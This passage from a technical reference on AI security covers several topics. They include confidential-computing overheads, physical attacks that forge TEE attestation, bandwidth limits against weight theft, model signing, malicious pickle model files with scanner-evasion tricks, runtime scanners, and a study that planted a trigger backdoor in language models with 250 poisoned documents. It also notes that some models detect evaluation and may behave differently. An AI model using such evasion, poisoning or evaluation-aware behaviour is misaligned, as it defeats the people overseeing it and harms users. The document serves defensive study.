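The hospital is in the weakest position. NVIDIA does not claim that its technology protects against a malicious program supplied by the model provider. The attestation report would contain the correct hashes for such a program, but the hospital cannot tell from hashes alone what the program does with patient letters. It needs someone it trusts to read the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from that code. Even then, the hospital's own application could write every letter to an unprotected log before encrypting it.

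The cloud provider no longer controls what is inside the sealed environment, but it can still switch off the server, block the network or refuse to start the program. The environment therefore protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability. The provider also can no longer watch the model from outside, which makes monitoring harder.

### What the protection costs

In NVIDIA's own benchmark, confidential computing on its Blackwell GPUs reduced throughput, meaning tokens produced per second, by an average of just under 4 per cent. The company ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, with between 4 and 256 requests at a time and with inputs of two lengths. The loss ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 per cent across the 14 combinations. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but only 2 of the combinations reached that level. The body of its article says "up to" 98 per cent, which is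 closer to the data.

Two other groups measured older GPUs. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla rented a single H100 in Google's cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but they divide the difference by the throughput in confidential mode. As a share of normal throughput, which the table uses, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent.

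| Measured by | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 system | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), long answers, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 GPUs | The same | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 GPU | Inference with unpatched standard software | 35–39% |
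| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 GPUs | Training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 GPU | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 GPU | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 GPUs | Inference with various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, no GPU | Llama2 7B, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 4–10% |

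Asad and Grunseid's measurements explain much of the spread. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that may have a commercial interest in low figures, but their method is careful. They ran each workload on the same machine, disks and GPUs with the protection on and off, and found that the arithmetic hardly slows down and the delay comes from communication.

To produce a token, the processor sends the GPU a series of small jobs, called kernels. Sending one took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with the protection on. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of a language model, with about 181 jobs, and the protection raised the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The extra 12 microseconds per job accounts for only about 2.2 of the added 3.7 milliseconds, though they call this estimate a minimum. When they recorded the whole series in advance and sent it as a single package, the step took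 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

This is why the same hardware can lose 1 per cent of its performance or almost 40. Spreading a model over several GPUs adds a second overhead, because the GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other. They exchange a lot of data in training, and bundling jobs does not reduce it. Chrapek and colleagues found a similar problem with processors. TDX had an overhead of between 12 and 24 per cent when they spread a model over two processors, since these also encrypt the data they exchange.

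It is less clear why the two studies of the H100 differ so much. Wang and colleagues did not break down where the time went. They found that the larger model reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in normal mode. An operator who tested the system only under light load would buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity on similar systems as a starting point, then testing with real traffic.

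With a 3 per cent loss, an operator needs 103 protected GPUs to do the work of 100 ordinary ones. With a 17.5 per cent loss the number rises to 121, and with a 39 per cent loss to 164. An operator can reach NVIDIA's 98 per cent on recent hardware with well-tuned software, but should not budget for it on an older cluster.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment built for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which an outsider would struggle to get but the server's owner already has.

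The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports from fully updated Intel servers that had the manufacturer's trusted status. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that any software is running in a sealed environment. The researchers demonstrated this by running AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They did so without breaking the GPU, by forging the processor's part of the evidence and presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They also extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

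The weakness is in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data stored in the same place is encrypted to the same result, so an observer can learn from repetitions without knowing the key. Earlier versions of SGX did not have this flaw, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Changing the encryption allowed Intel to raise the limit to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the encryption on existing processors.

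A forged report is worse for the software company and its hospital customer than one compromised server. The key service gives the weights' decryption key to any machine that presents a valid report, and a forger can make such a report on any machine. The hospital's software would also accept the forged report and encrypt its letters so that the forger could read them. An attacker who controls a single server can therefore undermine every service that accepts reports from that server's processor.

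The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of Intel's protection. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel cited a 2021 publication that had already described this limit, and it advised users to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. AMD does sometimes fix flaws it considers out of scope, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates for another weakness that requires physical access.

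Intel and AMD are right that their technical documents excluded these attacks, but many customers want the technology to hide their computations from the cloud provider, which has physical access to all its servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a trusted execution environment as a way to do this. RAND also requires protection against physical attack in the environments it recommends for its two highest security levels, and the processors in these tests do not offer it.

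The risk from these attacks depends on who has physical access to the machine. A large cloud provider guards its buildings, and the sealed environment still prevents a remote intruder or a curious administrator from reading the memory directly. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The risk is much greater for a software company that installs its model on a customer's server and relies on the sealed environment to prevent copying, because the customer has as much time as they want to take the server apart.

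Chuang and colleagues suggest that a key service either require proof that a server is in a known data centre or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. Either check would stop a forger with a server at home, but both bring back some of the trust in the operator that attestation was meant to replace.

Attackers without physical access can also use side channels, which reveal information through the way a program runs. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which software on the host traced which parts of its memory a TDX virtual machine used. Such a trace could help reveal a user's text if a program looks up each fragment of it in a table, even though the trace does not directly show the memory's contents. AMD considers such techniques out of scope for its own product and advises developers to write code whose behaviour does not depend on secret data. NVIDIA also lists side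 channels as an exclusion.

### Computing without decrypting

Cryptographers have developed two ways to avoid trusting the hardware of the machine that does the computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. If $\mathrm{Enc}$ encrypts, $\mathrm{Dec}$ decrypts and $\mathrm{Eval}$ carries out a calculation $f$ on encrypted data, then

$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Eval}(f, \mathrm{Enc}(x))) = f(x)$$

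The hospital would encrypt a letter, and the server would return an encrypted summary that only the hospital could decrypt. Someone who attached a device to the server's memory would learn nothing useful about the letter, because the server never has the key. But the server normally holds the model's weights in readable form. To hide those from the cloud provider, the software company would also have to encrypt them, which requires even more computation.

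In secure multiparty computation, several parties each hold a random-looking piece of the data and compute the result together. The unit from the beginning of this reference, with weights 2 and −1, can serve as an example. Its input (3, 4) is the sum of (10, −5) and (−7, 9), so one server can take the first pair and another server the second. They compute

$$2 \cdot 10 - (-5) = 25, \qquad 2 \cdot (-7) - 9 = -23$$

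and the sum of their results is 2, the correct answer, although neither server has seen the input. The next operation replaces negative numbers with zero. If each server did this alone, they would get 25 and 0, and the sum would be wrong. They have to exchange messages according to a special protocol to get this step right without revealing the number, and a language model contains a vast number of such steps. The secrecy also depends on the servers not pooling their pieces, so different organisations should run them. In this example both servers know the weights, and hiding those takes further steps.

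Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation offer mathematical guarantees of confidentiality that a trusted execution environment cannot match. But with homomorphic encryption alone, the user cannot verify that the server did the right calculation, whereas a trusted execution environment is designed to protect integrity too. Some multiparty protocols can detect cheating, with additional overhead.

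The main obstacle is speed. Chrapek and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption can increase computing time and data size by up to 10,000 times, and that even small image-recognition networks take minutes. At the upper limit, a 10-second answer would take more than a day. Even the worst performance losses from confidential computing are small by comparison. The 10,000-times figure is an upper bound and does not come from tests on language models, but Chrapek and colleagues still conclude that language-model inference is out of reach for the method. They say multiparty computation has similar practical problems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider homomorphic encryption too immature for the scale of AI inference.

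### Limiting how fast data can leave

If an intruder does reach the decrypted weights, a limit on outgoing traffic, the measure that divided RAND's experts, can still slow the theft. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each comes to $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. If the environment that holds it can send at most 100 megabits per second to the outside, copying it out takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^8} = 80{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

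or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days. This assumes that the thief can use the whole connection without anyone noticing.

Even 1 megabit per second is enough for about 600 users who each receive 50 tokens of text per second. Images or video would quickly exceed that rate. A service with more users needs more capacity, and every additional connection gives a thief another way to send out the stolen model, so the owner has to limit the total capacity as well as the capacity of each connection.

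Limits like Anthropic's also give the owner time to notice a theft. A thief who needs three months has to stay hidden that long while the owner looks for unusual traffic. By the time the theft is complete, the model may also have lost most of its lead over openly available ones.

Smaller targets take much less time to steal. At 1 megabit per second, a thief can send out the law firm's 17-megabyte adapter in a little over two minutes. Storing each weight in half a byte halves that time but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The decryption key is smaller still. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage, where no one limited the traffic, needs only a 256-bit key, which takes less than a millisecond to send. The owner therefore has to limit access to encrypted copies too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss a related threat, in which thieves steal encrypted weights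 and keep them until someone finds a way to break the encryption.

Limiting network traffic does not prevent someone from carrying a disk with the model on it out of the building. It also does not prevent model extraction, in which an attacker uses the model's ordinary answers to copy it.

### Data centres built to withstand states

Governments and AI companies that fear the most capable foreign intelligence services need more than sealed chips in an ordinary data centre. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) examines the threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) goes much further and proposes a facility that meets SL5, RAND's highest security level.

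RAND's design divides the system into strictly separate parts and controls the traffic between them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. A diode that lets requests in, for example, cannot also let weights out. The model's answers still have to leave, so the rules for exchanging data between parts become critical. RAND wants designers to verify these rules with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. The most sensitive components should have only the functions they need, since each extra function could contain a flaw.

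In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable. It now says companies could build SL5 centres with proven technology, at least for running models already trained. But it also recommends that they start with detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim rests on engineering analysis and has not been tested against a real attacker.

The design limits outside connections, keeps the software fixed and allows few people to enter, restrictions that many customers would not accept. A model in such a centre would presumably be a poor fit for tasks that require browsing the web or using a customer's other systems, and engineers could not install new features whenever they liked. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

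Even a perfect sealed environment would protect only the model its owner put there. Suppose someone had poisoned the training data of the hospital's model so that its summaries leave out a certain drug allergy. The measurements would match the approved software, the key service would release the key, and the sealed environment would deliver the dangerous summary confidentially and unaltered. Encryption also does not prevent misuse by people who are allowed to use the model. A hospital clerk with a valid account could ask it to find a well-known patient's letters, and the cloud provider would see only encrypted traffic.

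## Proving that a model is the one that was approved

A sealed environment can prove which software it loaded, but someone must first establish that the model inside is the right one. Suppose the hospital tests a language model for summarising patient letters, approves it in March and installs it on a second server in June. Before using that server, hospital staff want to know that the file is unaltered, that it comes from the maker named on the download page, and that the model behaves as intended.

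Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. A faulty disk can corrupt a file from the genuine maker, an impostor's file can arrive unaltered, and an intact model from a reputable company can still leave drug allergies out of its summaries.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises makers to publish claims about a model as signed statements. Customers can then see who made a claim and decide whether to trust them. The signature proves only who made the claim, so a company can sign a statement that its model scored 95 per cent on an allergy test it never ran.

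### From a hash to a signature

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

Under EN 304 223, others should be able to use the published hashes to verify the "authenticity" of model components. But an impostor can also publish a hash that matches a fake model, so the hospital has to get the hash from a source the impostor does not control, or the maker has to sign it.

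To sign something, the maker uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For a message $m$ and a signature $s$,

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, s) = \text{true}$$

The check fails if anyone changes $m$ or signs with a different private key. The hospital must also know that the public key belongs to the maker. It often relies on a certificate, a document in which an organisation it trusts states who owns the key.

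### Signing a model made of several files

The hospital's model might consist of two weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (the table that turns text into tokens) and a template that puts each conversation into the format the model requires. If the maker signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another. Every signature would still be valid, even though the maker never released that combination.

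The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which an open-source security foundation released in June 2025, avoids this by using one signature for the whole collection. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The maker's software hashes every file and writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, so the model files do not change.

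The hospital's software checks the signature on the manifest. It then computes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the list.

| What an attacker does | What the check shows |
|---|---|
| Changes one weight | One file's hash differs from the manifest |
| Changes a weight and corrects the manifest | The signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Changes both and signs with their own key | The signature is valid but belongs to the wrong person |
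| Adds a file | The two lists differ |
| Signs an altered model with the maker's stolen key | Nothing wrong |
| Supplies an old, genuine version with a known flaw | Nothing wrong |

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a software package that implements the specification, offers some protection against stolen keys. A maker can log in to an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub, and sign with a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-term key to steal. The service records each signature in a public log that only allows additions. This log is of little use unless the maker checks it for signatures they did not create.

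The old version passes because a signature shows only that the maker released a model, not that the hospital approved it. The hospital therefore needs its own record of which manifest it tested. CoSAI suggests computing a single hash for the entire manifest, and the hospital could write that hash into its approval form.

CoSAI also wants makers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication. Customers should check the model after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. Each check hashes the whole model, which at one gigabyte per second takes 14 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model and about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the GPU, since every round of fine-tuning or conversion requires new hashes and a new signature. Splitting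 large files and hashing the parts in parallel also saves time.

### Signatures that nobody checks

HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's NGC model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that NVIDIA signs its catalogue models, but operators still have to set up the signature check themselves when they download a model to a server. Without that check, an altered model will load as easily as a genuine one. Red Hat ships a tool that can add the check automatically before a model starts.

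Makers also often sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other auxiliary files, which developers tend to edit after signing the weights. Signing and checking the complete bundle would prevent the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this because they expect users to change the templates.

Converting a model produces a file with a new hash, so the maker's signature on the original does not cover it. Many people who run open models on their own machines use a quantised copy, usually made by somebody other than the maker, which stores each weight in about half a byte instead of two bytes. The conversion software divides the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block and stores every weight as a small whole number. With a scale of 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 7, which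 stands for 0.35.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. They checked whether an outsider could use the published information to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. None of the 198 recorded everything this requires, partly because the file format has no field for the compiler and its settings, which can affect how the software rounds numbers and picks scales.

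Some of these conversions can be reproduced exactly, given enough detail. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories and could not reproduce any of the files of a common four-bit type from the published descriptions alone. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files they attempted, bit for bit.

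A signature from the person who converts a model does not rule out tampering, because that person could insert a backdoor during the conversion and then sign the result. Repeating the conversion would reveal the change, but it would not catch an attacker who prepares the original weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after an honest conversion. The hospital's safest course is to convert the signed original itself and then test the copy it will use.

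### Records of how somebody made a model

Signatures can also cover information about a model's history. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* distinguishes the OMS signature from a provenance record, which describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials, which lists what went into it, including training datasets, the base model and software dependencies. Developers can use SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for securing software supply chains, as a framework for provenance, and CycloneDX ML-BOM as a format for the bill of materials.

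A provenance record for the hospital's model could state that the software company's build server fine-tuned version 3 of an open model on a certain dataset on 4 March, and give the hashes of the inputs and the result. If researchers later find a flaw in version 3, the hospital can search its bills of materials for every system that depends on it. Without those bills, the hospital would have to ask each supplier and rely on someone's memory.

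These records are only as accurate as the people or machines that write them. A company that trained on stolen patient letters could leave the letters out of these records. A record that the build server writes and signs automatically is harder to falsify, because an attacker has to interfere with the server or its key as well as the model.

EN 304 223 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If somebody reports that a website served poisoned pages for one week in May, developers can check whether they copied the site that week.

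Behaviour can also change while the signed files stay the same. Suppose an administrator shortens the hospital's system prompt and the summaries stop mentioning doses. The prompt may be in the application's settings, outside the signed bundle. ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how a system works. The hospital could use that log to connect the missing doses with the edit.

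System operators should also be able to restore a "known good state". For the hospital, this means keeping the March versions of the weights, tokenizer, template, system prompt and supporting software together. If it restored only the weights, the faulty prompt would remain. ETSI recommends rather than requires both the prompt log and the ability to restore.

### Model files that run code

A signed file can also be dangerous to open. Many models use pickle, a Python storage format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, which can include calls to named functions. Ordinary files use these calls to recreate complicated objects, but an attacker can use one to run an operating-system command as soon as somebody loads the model, with that person's permissions.

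*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a malicious file presented as a language model. The model would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a connection that let the attacker control the victim's computer. In its first three days on Hugging Face, the file was downloaded 108 times, and none of the site's scanners flagged it.

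Formats such as SafeTensors, which hold only numbers, remove this danger. But the code for the architecture and any special processing steps then has to come from elsewhere, and it can be malicious too. Formats designed to be safer can also have flaws. In early 2025, researchers disclosed that a model in the .keras format could run code even with its safe mode switched on. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scanners on Hugging Face still missed such files weeks later.

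Most scanners read a file without running it and look for functions on a list of forbidden calls. An attacker can use an unlisted function that does the same thing, or compress the file in a way the scanner cannot open but the loading software can. Ali and Case tried 29 published variants of such tricks. The four scanners they tested caught between 9 and 19 of them.

Adding more functions to the list creates false alarms, since harmless models may need the same functions. Two of the scanners flagged 16 of 252 harmless files, about 6 per cent, because they used getattr, a common Python function. That rate is too high because malicious models are rare. In a sample of 10,000 models from Hugging Face, the four scanners between them flagged 565, of which manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious.

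The opposite approach is to list the functions a model may call and block all others. PickleBall, which does this, blocked all 84 malicious files in a test set but also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

### Watching what a model does to the computer

Runtime analysis means loading the model in an isolated environment and recording its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. An attacker can call an obscure function or hide the call under several layers of compression, but code that steals a password file still has to open the file and send its contents somewhere.

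MOAT, a system by Digregorio and colleagues, flags any action by a model that isn't on a list of expected actions. Models that run on the same software framework perform similar actions on the computer during a given phase, such as loading or inference. To build the lists, Digregorio and colleagues ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 real ones, recorded the actions and checked by hand that each was legitimate. The list for each combination of framework and phase has between 4 and 21 entries. If a model tries to contact a remote server while loading from a local disk, for example, MOAT reports it without having to identify the attacker's technique.

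ModelShield, Ali and Case's system, checks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is opening a file with login credentials, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data. Opening the file alone does not trigger an alarm. The framework itself makes thousands of system calls unrelated to an attack, so ModelShield traces each call to the loading or inference step that caused it, even when the model starts other programs. It also gives the model an artificial input, such as a random image, in case malicious code runs only during inference.

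Both groups used the PickleBall test set and surveyed models in public repositories.

| | MOAT | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|
| Public models examined | 77,974, loading only | 145,000, loading and inference |
| Flagged and confirmed malicious | 23 | 41 |
| False alarms on the test set | 0 of 254 | 0 of 252 |
| Malicious files missed, original labels | 21 of 80 (26%) | 37 of 84 (44%) |
| Malicious files missed after the researchers' adjustments | 0 of 59 | 32 of 84 |

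The file counts differ because Digregorio and colleagues left out three files that attack only Windows and relabelled one that contained nothing malicious. They have a zero in the last row because they reclassified another 21 files as harmless under their own definition. Eighteen of these do little more than print a message, and the others fail to run or do nothing harmful by themselves. Ali and Case's 37 misses included similar files, along with 5 that needed software missing from the test computer. ModelShield caught those 5 once Ali and Case installed that software.

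A hospital would probably want to reject that file because somebody put unauthorised code in it, even though it is reasonable not to count a printed message as an attack. A scanner that reads the file can catch such code before it does harm, so Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

In the survey of public models, all 23 models that MOAT flagged were malicious, which shows that it rarely raises false alarms. However, nobody checked the other 77,951 for malicious models it had missed, and the survey left out more than 10,000 files that needed additional software. Ali and Case report that the older scanners caught between 29 and 93 per cent of the 41 files that ModelShield found, but this comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any that ModelShield missed. In the sample of 10,000 models, ModelShield found 5 of the 8 malicious ones. It also caught all 29 published evasion variants.

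ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90 per cent of models within 35.5 seconds. One copy can process about 4,900 models a day, which is fast enough for a large hub running several copies and more than enough for a hospital that installs a few models a year. Neither system can observe code that doesn't run during the analysis, so an attacker could have the code wait for a certain date or input, or check whether somebody is monitoring it.

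### A signed model trained on poisoned data

Digregorio and colleagues exclude data poisoning from the threats MOAT addresses. The fault in a poisoned model is in its answers. The model carries out the same kinds of arithmetic as any other and does not need to open a file or contact a server.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For a long time, researchers commonly assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to plant one, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

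The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

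A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages could produce that much text, but would still have to get it past the developer's selection and filtering. The study planted only a very simple behaviour, the output of gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy for users to notice. Making a model leave out one allergy from an otherwise good summary would be much harder. The researchers could not say whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion weights, but their results undermine the assumption that a larger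 training set makes a model safer by diluting the poison.

If a developer unknowingly trains on such documents and then signs the model, the hospital's hashes will match, the signature will belong to the right company, and the provenance record will correctly describe the training. The documentation may even list the web addresses of the poisoned pages, among millions of others, but nobody will look for them until somebody reports a problem.

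ETSI requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. These tests can catch poisoning that affects ordinary inputs. If the model leaves out penicillin allergies, the hospital can discover this by testing it on letters that cover each common allergy. An arbitrary trigger is much harder to find. Even if testers knew it consisted of two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, trying all 2.5 billion combinations at ten a second would take about eight years. Researchers therefore also search for backdoors in a model's activations and use attribution methods to find shortcuts it has learned.

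### Which claims each technique supports

| Technique | Unaltered | From the stated maker | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, if the reference hash is genuine | Only if the hash comes directly from the maker | No |
| Signature over all files | Yes | Yes, if the maker's key or account is secure | No |
| Provenance record and bill of materials | Only with a signed hash of the model | Yes, if signed, with details of how they made it | No, but helps trace a known fault |
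| Prompt audit log | Reveals changes outside the signed files | No | No, but may explain a change |
| Repeating a conversion | Shows that the copy matches its source | No | No |
| Scanning and runtime analysis | No | No | Only that they found no attack on the computer |
| Evaluation | No | No | For the inputs tested |

Attestation extends the first claim to the software loaded on a running server, and to the weights if the approved program checks them. The third claim has the weakest support because it covers every input the model might receive, and the hospital can test only some of them.

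This also makes it harder to identify a known good state. If the hospital learns in September that one of the model's training datasets contained poisoned documents, going back to the March version will help only if that version did not use that dataset. The bill of materials can show which earlier versions, if any, did not use it. If there are none, the hospital has to find another model or have its staff write the summaries.

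## Monitoring and observability in training and production

The hospital can test its summarising model on only some of the letters it will receive, so it also has to monitor the model in use. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons for monitoring. A model can answer the same request differently each time, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

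What the hospital can learn by watching depends on its telemetry: the logs, measurements and traces that the running system emits.

### Observability in control theory and in software

The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave observability a precise meaning around 1960. A system is observable if someone who sees only its outputs over time can work out its internal state. For a simple system that moves in steps,

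$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $A$ describes how the state changes, and $C$ describes which part of it the sensors measure. If the state consists of two numbers, the system is observable exactly when the matrix

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 2, which means that neither row is a multiple of the other.

Take a train that moves along a straight track at a constant speed. Its state is its position and its speed, and every second the position grows by the speed:

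$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A sensor that measures position has $C = (1 \;\; 0)$, so $CA = (1 \;\; 1)$ and the rank is 2. If it reads 5 metres and then 8 metres, the train started at 5 metres and travels at 3 metres per second. A speedometer has $C = CA = (0 \;\; 1)$, so the rank is only 1. It reads 3 wherever the train is, so more readings would not reveal the position, and the engineers would have to install another sensor.

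Software engineers borrowed the word "observability" to describe how well they can work out what is happening inside a system from what it emits. The lesson about sensors still holds, because a hospital that records only response times cannot tell from them which letters the model summarised badly. But software engineers have no equivalent of Kalman's rank test, which requires exact equations for the system. Nobody has these for a service that combines a web application, a database, a language model and several hundred doctors. A software team usually finds out how observable its system is when it tries to explain a fault.

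Neural networks also discard information as they compute an answer. The unit with weights 2 and −1 gives 2 for the inputs (3, 4), (2, 2) and (1, 0), so its output alone is not enough to identify the input. Similarly, a log of summaries does not show what the model computed to produce them. ETSI recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this could help against security threats, which requires different tools from ordinary logging.

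Monitoring is narrower than observability. It means watching chosen signals for conditions specified in advance, such as a summary that takes longer than ten seconds. Suppose doctors at a hospital complain that summaries of dermatology letters have left out doses since Tuesday, and nobody had set an alarm for that. If the telemetry includes the ward, model version and prompt version for every request, staff can compare Monday with Tuesday and find that the prompt changed overnight. They can then add missing doses to the conditions they monitor by creating an automatic check.

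Usage varies, and Rao and colleagues call any measurement of a system after deployment "monitoring", including investigations like this one.

### What to record in each phase

RAND's table of controls lists logging and observability in all four phases of a model's life. Records have to exist before anyone needs them, so someone has to decide early what to keep.

| Phase | Signal | What it can reveal |
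|---|---|---|
| Training | Loss | A stalled run, or a sudden jump after bad data |
| Training | Gradient norm | Unstable training, often before the loss shows it |
| Training | Data lineage | Which examples the model had seen by a given step |
| Training | Checkpoint evaluations | An ability or a fault that appears partway through |
| Production | Requests | New kinds of input, or one account asking unusual questions |
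| Production | Outputs | Missing content, leaked secrets, harmful answers |
| Production | Tool calls | Actions in other systems that nobody asked for |
| Production | Latency and errors | Overload, failing components, some attacks on availability |
| Production | Cost | Runaway agents, stolen accounts |

The gradient norm measures how strongly the current examples push on the weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the gradient $\nabla L$. If the norm has been near 1 for days and jumps to 50, the next update could damage the model. With data lineage, engineers can look up which documents the model was training on at that step, remove the faulty ones and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Without data lineage, they can still restart, but they may run into the same documents again.

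Loss and gradient norm are poor detectors of deliberate poisoning because both are computed from averages over many examples. In the poisoning experiments on a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 harmful documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Even if each of those tokens had added 10 to the loss, the average over the whole run would have risen by only 0.000016. Checkpoint evaluations would have caught the backdoor only if a test contained the trigger.

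ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions in production, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and follow the system's performance over time. An operator could therefore meet the mandatory part of this principle without reading the logs.

### A trace of one agent task

A log entry describes one event, but many AI systems now work in several steps. An agent, for example, is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, such as a database search or an email function, and acts on the results. Engineers follow an agent's work with a trace, which records everything the system did for one task. A trace consists of spans, each recording the start, end and details of a single operation.

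Suppose a hospital clerk asks an agent to find a patient's last blood test and prepare a reminder letter if it was more than a year ago. The trace might look like this, with operation names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for telemetry.

| Span | Seconds | Details in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 0.0–7.9 | Agent version, conversation number |
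| `chat` | 0.0–1.3 | 900 tokens in, 40 out |
| `retrieval` | 1.3–1.7 | Data source: test results |
| `chat` | 1.7–2.9 | 1,600 tokens in, 35 out |
| `execute_tool` | 2.9–5.9 | Tool: create letter; error: timeout |
| `chat` | 5.9–7.9 | 1,700 tokens in, 60 out |

The first span covers the whole task and contains the other five. An engineer can see that the letter tool was the slowest step and that it failed. The trace also shows why the model processed 4,200 input tokens for a conversation that never exceeded 1,700. The agent resent the earlier text with every call.

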